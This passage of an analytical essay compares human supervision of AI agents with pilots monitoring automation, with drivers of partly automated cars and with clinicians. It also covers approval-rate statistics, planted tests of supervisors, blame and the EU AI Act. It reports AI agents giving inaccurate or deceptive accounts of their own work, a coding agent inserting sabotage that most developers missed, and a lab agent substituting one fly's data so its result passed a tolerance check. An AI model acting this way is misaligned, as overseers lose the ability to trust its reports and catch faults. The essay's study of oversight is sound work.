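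Pilots who more often reported thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors, a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had stopped following along while the computer navigated, and so had lost practice. But they may have been weaker navigators to begin with. The study tested each pilot only once, so we don't know how well they navigated before they flew automated aircraft. A 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues cite is better evidence of decline. It trained people to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. They had kept most of their hand-eye skills, but their thinking skills had deteriorated significantly.

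Taking over from an agent relies almost entirely on the skills that pilots lost. The physical part is trivial, since anyone can click a button. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Operator, for example, let users take control of the agent's browser. A user who does this then has to find out which forms the agent has already submitted, what it assumed and what remains to be done. A programmer who takes over a half-finished change to the gym's billing code has the same problem, and may find that the agent has tried and abandoned two other approaches.

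Unlike a pilot near the ground, the programmer has time to reconstruct all this. But the pilot once had the skills and may only need practice, while the programmer may never have written in the language the agent chose. Some agents also produce more than one person could, so whoever takes over can stop the work but can't continue it at the same rate.

If pilots no longer understand what the automation is doing, their rule is to reduce it one level at a time until they do. Supervisors could copy this by going back to approving each command, then giving the agent one small task at a time, and only then doing the work themselves.

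### An agent's account of its own work

An autopilot does not misreport what it has done, but Passi and Singh write that AI systems' explanations of their own steps are often inaccurate, incomplete or deceptive.

Cockpit instruments can also give false information, as the faulty altimeter did, but an airliner has a second altimeter for comparison, and pilots learn not to trust a single instrument. A supervisor needs an equivalent source that doesn't depend on what the agent writes, such as a record of the commands it ran or a test the supervisor runs. Developers who have learned to rely on the agent's summary may not look for one. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code.

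### Licences, certified limits and shared risk

The pilots in these studies work within institutions that supervisors of agents mostly lack:

| | Airline pilots | Supervisors of AI agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Required, with rules on recent practice | Usually none; anyone with an account can supervise a coding agent |
| Practice with failures | Compulsory simulator sessions | Up to the employer or the user |
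| Limits of the equipment | Certified for stated conditions | Broad uses, with no comparable list of conditions |
| Incident reports | Established schemes that whole fleets learn from | Reports on some incidents, such as OpenAI's on Hugging Face |
| Physical risk | On board with the passengers | Usually none |

The rules on how often pilots must practice already reflect the difference between manual and thinking skills. US pilots who haven't flown for almost two years may still fly without passengers in good visibility, but after six months they lose the right to fly on instruments, which takes more thought. European airline pilots must spend 48 hours in simulators every three years.

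An agent's lack of certified limits probably makes the supervisor's job harder than its lack of a licence does. Pilots may not use an automatic landing system above its maximum crosswind, and even a tired pilot can check the wind against that limit. Nobody can set such a limit for a general-purpose agent with the same confidence because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, testers can't list every sequence of actions it might take. They add that testing many-step work costs too much for most organisations that use agents. The supervisor therefore has to judge from the work itself whether the task is beyond the agent's abilities, and that judgement can become outdated when the developer releases a new model.

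Incident reporting in aviation helps one crew learn from another's near miss. A programmer who stops an agent just before it deletes a customer database has little reason to tell anyone outside the company, so other users of the same agent don't learn from the incident. Passi and Singh recommend clear procedures for reporting failures, access to the relevant records and independent review. These measures would help designers and employers most, while supervisors would benefit only later, through a better product.

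Nearly all the experiments on pilots took place in simulators, where nobody could be hurt. So even if pilots monitor better when their own lives are at stake, that wouldn't explain why those findings would fail to apply to agents. Crews still missed or skipped many checks on the 60 real flights that Dismukes and Berman report, where the pilots did share the risk.

It is also unclear how much the other institutions improve monitoring. They surely contribute to aviation's safety record, but Casner and colleagues found that pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training did no better with the faulty instruments than pilots who hadn't. The researchers suspect the training covers only a few familiar failures.

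### What happened when cars became partly automatic

Partly automated cars have already provided one test of whether cockpit findings apply outside aviation. The car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. Drivers have far less training than pilots, usually no second person to check them, and often only seconds to react. Poor monitoring has appeared in cars too, which suggests that it doesn't depend on something particular to cockpits.

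Casner, Hutchins and Norman (2016), in *The challenges of partially automated driving*, warned that it would. Casner's team had already begun studying drivers in 2014. The warning came before the best-known evidence, so it was a prediction that could have turned out wrong.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) tested drivers on a track. After 30 minutes of highly reliable automated driving, the car in front changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag that the automation didn't respond to. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. The drivers who crashed saw the object but expected the car to deal with it.

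The 747 pilots who looked at the wrong mode and did nothing made a similar mistake. In both cases, people also had to realise that they needed to act, so making them look was not enough.

Also in 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator, whose job was to watch the road, had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause, and said that Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency contributed. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

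We can't tell from one crash how often such lapses occur, but it does show that hiring someone to watch doesn't prevent them, and that a company can make them more likely by changing the conditions of the job. *What Do We Tell the Drivers?* (Casner and Hutchins, 2019) proposes minimum training standards for drivers of partly automated cars. Instructions did not prevent the crashes on the test track, so such training would probably have to include practice with failures.

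The evidence from cars shows that these failures also happen outside cockpits. It gives weaker support for applying the findings to agents, because cars share some features with aircraft that agents lack. Both move continuously, seldom fail and leave little time to react. A programmer who reviews finished code isn't in the position of a driver on the test track, but a user who watches an agent that has worked perfectly for weeks is much closer to it, particularly if the agent is about to do something irreversible.

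### Where the comparison fails in medicine

Medicine is a test case with fewer of those features, because doctors often have time to think and don't have a vehicle to control. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) ask which of aviation's lessons apply to medical AI in *Flight rules for clinical AI*. The group includes eye doctors and members of Lufthansa's flight safety department. Their paper makes an argument and doesn't report an experiment.

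Ong and colleagues think the comparison between aviation and medicine fails in several places. Patients vary more than aircraft of the same type, and unlike passengers, they make decisions about their own care. Aviation has well-funded central bodies to enforce safety rules, while medicine's equivalents are often fragmented. Ong and colleagues also consider systems that generate text a new problem, because older cockpit automation had defined failure modes and standard alerts, while a language model can give a wrong answer as confidently as a right one. They regard it as an open question whether developers can build such systems to stay within clear limits and report their own uncertainty.

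Most of this also applies to agents. Programs vary as patients do, and a user who changes the requirements halfway through resembles a patient who declines a treatment. These differences make it harder to write a single procedure than it is for an airline with a fleet of identical aircraft, but they are no reason to expect supervisors to stay more alert or keep their skills longer.

Ong and colleagues cite direct evidence of skill loss in medicine. After doctors began regularly using AI to help find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies, their detection rate without it was six percentage points lower. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. But it concerns current AI and trained professionals, and it fits what Casner and colleagues suspected about pilots. Colonoscopy software only points things out while the doctor does the examination. A programmer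 who hands the whole task to an agent gets even less practice, so there is little reason to expect a smaller loss.

Ong and colleagues also worry about "never skilling", in which trainees who start out with AI don't acquire the skill. They suggest restricting AI until trainees have basic competence, setting a minimum amount of unaided practice for everyone, and occasionally switching the AI off without warning. They also propose tracking how often doctors agree with the AI. The agreement rate alone is as hard to interpret as the 97% approval rate for permission prompts, but it can be compared with how doctors do on the unaided cases. A software company could similarly give its programmers a few broken functions to fix without an agent each month, and record how many they still get right.

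## When oversight exists only in name

If an employer never tests its supervisors, its only evidence of oversight is a record that somebody approved the agent's work. That record looks the same whether the person examined the work or had almost no chance of finding a fault. In the second case, the oversight was in name only, even if the record is complete.

### Approval without the means to object

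Passi and Singh set out four conditions for effective oversight. Supervisors need to know what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. They need to observe its steps as well as its results, and to control which tools, data and actions it may use. They also need to intervene in time by pausing the agent, redirecting it or reversing what it has done. Intervention depends on the other three conditions, yet the agent builders Passi and Singh observed give it most of their attention. A confirmation prompt is often easier to add than a readable account of what the agent has done.

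The fly laboratory's agent got past a check that lacked some of these conditions. It had to compare how fast the flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory averages each fly's speed and then averages across the flies, but the agent copied one fly's data to stand in for the rest. The result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong", in a phrase Passi and Singh quote. The final numbers fell within the tolerance the laboratory had set, so the agent would have passed if the team had checked only those.

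Suppose five flies move at 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 millimetres a second, for an average of 10. An agent that mistakenly uses only one fly gets the right answer if it picks the middle one, but its answer is 40% too high if it picks the fastest. Someone who compares results with the expected value would catch the mistake only if the agent picked an unusual fly. In ordinary research there is no expected value, so that person would have nothing to compare the results with.

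To catch the mistake reliably, they would have to know that the laboratory averages each fly separately, and see those averages. They would also need the authority to send the work back, and enough time to do so before a colleague puts the number in a paper.

Supervisors can also have everything they need and still complete the steps without checking anything, like the pilots who answered checklist items without looking. An employer has to find out which problem it has, because better displays do little for supervisors who have stopped looking. Those who see only the final number need more information, and reminding them to be careful does little.

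### What an approval rate can't show

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but that rate alone doesn't show whether they review the prompts carefully. Suppose two supervisors each answer the same 1,000 prompts, two of which are dangerous. One reads every prompt and rejects both dangerous ones, along with 28 safe ones that looked suspicious. The other reads none and rejects 30 at random, so both have a 97% approval rate.

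| | Careful supervisor | Random supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous prompts rejected | 2 | 0.06 on average |
| Safe prompts rejected | 28 | 29.94 on average |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

The random supervisor approves both dangerous prompts about 94% of the time. The two supervisors still have identical approval rates, because nearly all prompts are safe and the rate mostly reflects how people treat those. A perfect supervisor would reject only the two dangerous prompts, approve 99.8%, and look more careless than the other two.

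Some regulators have nevertheless treated frequent agreement as a warning sign. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites European and British guidance under which a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. The random supervisor could satisfy such a rule by rejecting more prompts at random.

An approval rate can sometimes prove that oversight is poor, but never that it is good. If the employer later learns that 20 of the 1,000 prompts were dangerous, and the supervisor rejected only five in total, at least 15 dangerous ones got through.

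### Testing supervisors with planted actions

An employer can tell the two supervisors apart by mixing fake requests to approve dangerous actions in with the real requests. The employer should change only the text of the prompt, as in Anthropic's test of paid testers, so that nothing dangerous runs if the supervisor approves.

Suppose the employer plants 20 actions over several weeks and sets a pass mark of seven caught. If a supervisor catches each planted action with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of passing is:

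P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k), for k from 7 to 20

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 20 actions the supervisor catches.

| Share of dangerous actions the supervisor catches | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 3% (the random supervisor) | About one in a million |
| 15% | 2% |
| 30% | 39% |
| 40% | 75% |
| 50% | 94% |

The test is good at separating a supervisor with a 15% detection rate, close to that of the paid testers, from one with a 50% rate. The 50% supervisor fails the test only about 6% of the time. The test is much less reliable for people in between. A score of exactly seven gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 59% for the true detection rate.

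Shorter tests are less accurate. With five planted actions and two catches needed to pass, a supervisor who catches 15% of planted actions passes about 16% of the time, and one who catches 50% fails about 19% of the time. Retakes also weaken the test, since someone who catches 15% has roughly a one in five chance of passing the 20-action test at least once in ten attempts.

The employer also has to count how many safe prompts supervisors reject. A supervisor who rejects half of all prompts at random will catch about ten of the 20 planted actions and pass 94% of the time, while delaying about half of the safe actions.

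The choice of planted actions matters too, just as the choice of defects did in the programming study. A supervisor who is reading at all should catch a command that deletes an entire database, but catching one that deletes the right kind of file from the wrong folder requires understanding the job. A supervisor might catch every obvious command and hardly any of the subtle ones, so averaging the two catch rates could be misleading.

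A supervisor may also notice a fault but be unable to stop it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. If a supervisor notices half of all faults but can stop only 40% of those in time, they stop 20% overall. Some tests should therefore continue after the supervisor objects, to see whether anyone delays the release.

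### How planted tests may change behaviour

Supervisors who know that some actions are planted as tests will probably read more carefully, at least for a while. An employer may welcome this, but the results then show how supervisors perform when they expect a test, and the extra care may disappear when the tests stop.

Planting dangerous actions also makes them more common. If the employer adds 20 to work that already contains four, the supervisor encounters six times as many as usual. They may then reject prompts more readily, which raises their detection rate without making them better at telling dangerous prompts from safe ones.

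This effect isn't certain. In the 1992 flight simulation, people did no better when the program missed more malfunctions. An employer with many supervisors could test for it by planting one action in every 50 prompts for half of them and one in every 500 for the rest, then comparing the share each group catches.

Supervisors may also learn to recognize the tests. If every planted command deletes a customer table, they may get very good at spotting deletions but still miss data leaks. Their scores would then rise with little change in how many real dangers they catch. Several people should write the tests, preferably from real near misses, and replace them often.

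A supervisor who mistakes a real danger for a test may reject the action but skip other required steps, such as waking a colleague and revoking the agent's password. Supervisors should have to respond in the same way to every dangerous action, and learn only afterwards which ones the employer had planted. Telling them may also help with Bainbridge's worry that people stop trusting a system when someone makes it fail on purpose.

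Someone also has to keep a list of the defects planted in code, so that the company can remove any uncaught ones before customers receive the program.

### Observers in the cockpit

Planted actions can reveal that a supervisor misses a lot, but they don't explain why. Airlines study ordinary work with a method that could help, the Line Operations Safety Audit. Trained observers ride in the cockpit on scheduled flights and record the hazards the crew meets, the errors it makes and how it deals with them. The records are confidential, and the airline doesn't use them to discipline individual pilots. If it did, crews would have a strong reason to behave differently when observed.

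An observer could similarly sit beside agent supervisors, or watch recordings of their screens, for a random sample of sessions. The observer could note whether a supervisor opened a file before approving a change to it, or tried a refund before accepting the gym's billing code. The observer could then tell the careful supervisor from the random one within minutes, even in a session with no dangerous prompts.

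The crews that Dismukes and Berman report on skipped checks even with an observer sitting behind them. People probably behave better when someone is watching, but being watched evidently doesn't remove every bad habit. Observers also can't see whether a supervisor who looks at a command is thinking about it, so a planted action is a better test.

### Who takes the blame

When nominal oversight fails, the record shows who approved the work. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how that person can take blame that belongs partly to others. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, which protects the system's reputation.

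One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled.

American headlines concentrated on the pilots, who made the fatal mistake, but the equipment made it harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point, one pilot pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the nose was far too high, the computer rejected the sensor reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus had already recognised the problem with the sensors and begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft.

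Elish attributes part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then can't cope, the certified equipment has not malfunctioned, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

The same reasoning would blame a user who clicked "approve" on an agent's permission prompt, even though most of the paid testers approved the dangerous command too. When so many people make the same mistake, the problem is more likely to be the prompt than any one of them.

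Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, while its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose. Patients sued the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that the accidents became widely known only after months of inquiry.

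Official investigators often examine causes beyond the operator. The French report on Flight 447 discussed equipment and training, and the NTSB criticised Uber as well as its test driver. So moral crumple zones may be most likely where nobody investigates properly, and an error such as a wrong gym bill will never get an accident investigation. Passi and Singh want organisations to secure access to records and independent review before they adopt an agent, because otherwise they may have to depend on the vendor's goodwill after a failure.

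### Laws that require a human

Laws can encourage nominal oversight too. Green surveyed 41 policies, including laws and guidance documents, on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions based "solely" on automation, while others call for human discretion or "meaningful" human review. A ban on solely automated decisions gives an agency a reason to add someone who approves everything, because almost any human involvement technically satisfies the rule.

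Green has two main objections to these policies. Most of the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect. And by assuming that they can, the policies make it acceptable to use algorithms that are not good enough. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. The court still let judges use it in sentencing, on condition that they kept their discretion. Green argues that if people often need to overrule an algorithm, the government should improve it or stop using it.

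The evidence he cites is mostly about people who receive a prediction or a match. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number in detention. But staff who used a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

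Supervisors of agents may do better than judges in some kinds of work, because a programmer can test a refund in a minute, while a judge can't immediately test a prediction about a defendant. This possibility is a reason to measure how well supervisors do. Green proposes an alternative he calls institutional oversight, which would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it. A private company could adopt the evidence requirement by requiring results from planted tests before an agent gets access to customers' data.

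The EU's AI Act is more specific than most of the policies Green criticises. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text on human oversight, which requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

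According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles nearly cover Passi and Singh's four conditions. "Support" could include enough time, though the text doesn't mention time. Neither article sets a detection rate or requires anyone to measure one.

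The duty to make people aware of automation bias is probably the weakest part of the AI Act's oversight rules, because training about the bias had no detectable effect on professional aircrews. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty will be hard to enforce. An inspector can easily check that the instructions contain a warning, but not whether reviewers remember it when they are tired.

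Article 14 also has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities. Separate checks are sensible, but two people looking at the same blurry photograph may still make the same mistake.

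None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, for uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them, the National Law Review reports. The relevant sections of the Act now apply to these uses from December 2, 2027, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. They apply to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028, the last main date in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

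The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the change, explaining that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. It did not change the wording of Article 14, but it weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

Even once the duties take effect, they will not cover many supervisors of agents. They apply to high-risk systems, which would probably include an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that maintains a gym's billing program.

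### The case for naming someone anyway

A named, accountable person can be worth having even if they catch few faults. A customer whom the gym has overcharged needs someone who will look into it and can order a refund. A person who has to answer for an agent's work also has a reason to prevent faults, by asking for better tests or refusing to let the agent touch payment records. The developer on the shared system in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews had that kind of reason to read every line. Even a low detection rate does some good. If an agent attempts 40 dangerous actions a year, a supervisor who catches 15% of them stops six.

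Elish accepts part of this argument. She thinks it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines can't answer to society in a way that serves justice. But she objects that "human error" usually refers to the operator's error and seldom to the designer's.

Aviation at least gives the accountable person some power. The US rule that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft also makes that pilot the "final authority" on its operation, so a captain with doubts about the aircraft can refuse to take off. Elish thinks automation has taken over much of the control while responsibility has stayed with the pilot. Even so, a captain has far more authority than someone who can only approve or reject an agent's next command.

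Holding a supervisor accountable is therefore easier to defend when they have comparable authority. Passi and Singh want organisations to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its access, demand a rerun or contest a result before anyone relies on it. But to guard against the 34 dangerous actions this supervisor misses, a company still needs other measures, such as restricting what the agent can access.

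The company also has to choose whom to name as accountable. Green objects that human oversight policies shift accountability from the leaders who decide how a system works to frontline staff with little power. At the gym's software company, the programmer who approves changes can fairly be held accountable for running the refund test. But the manager who lets the agent write 30 functions a day and allows one hour to review them should answer for the faults that nobody had time to find.
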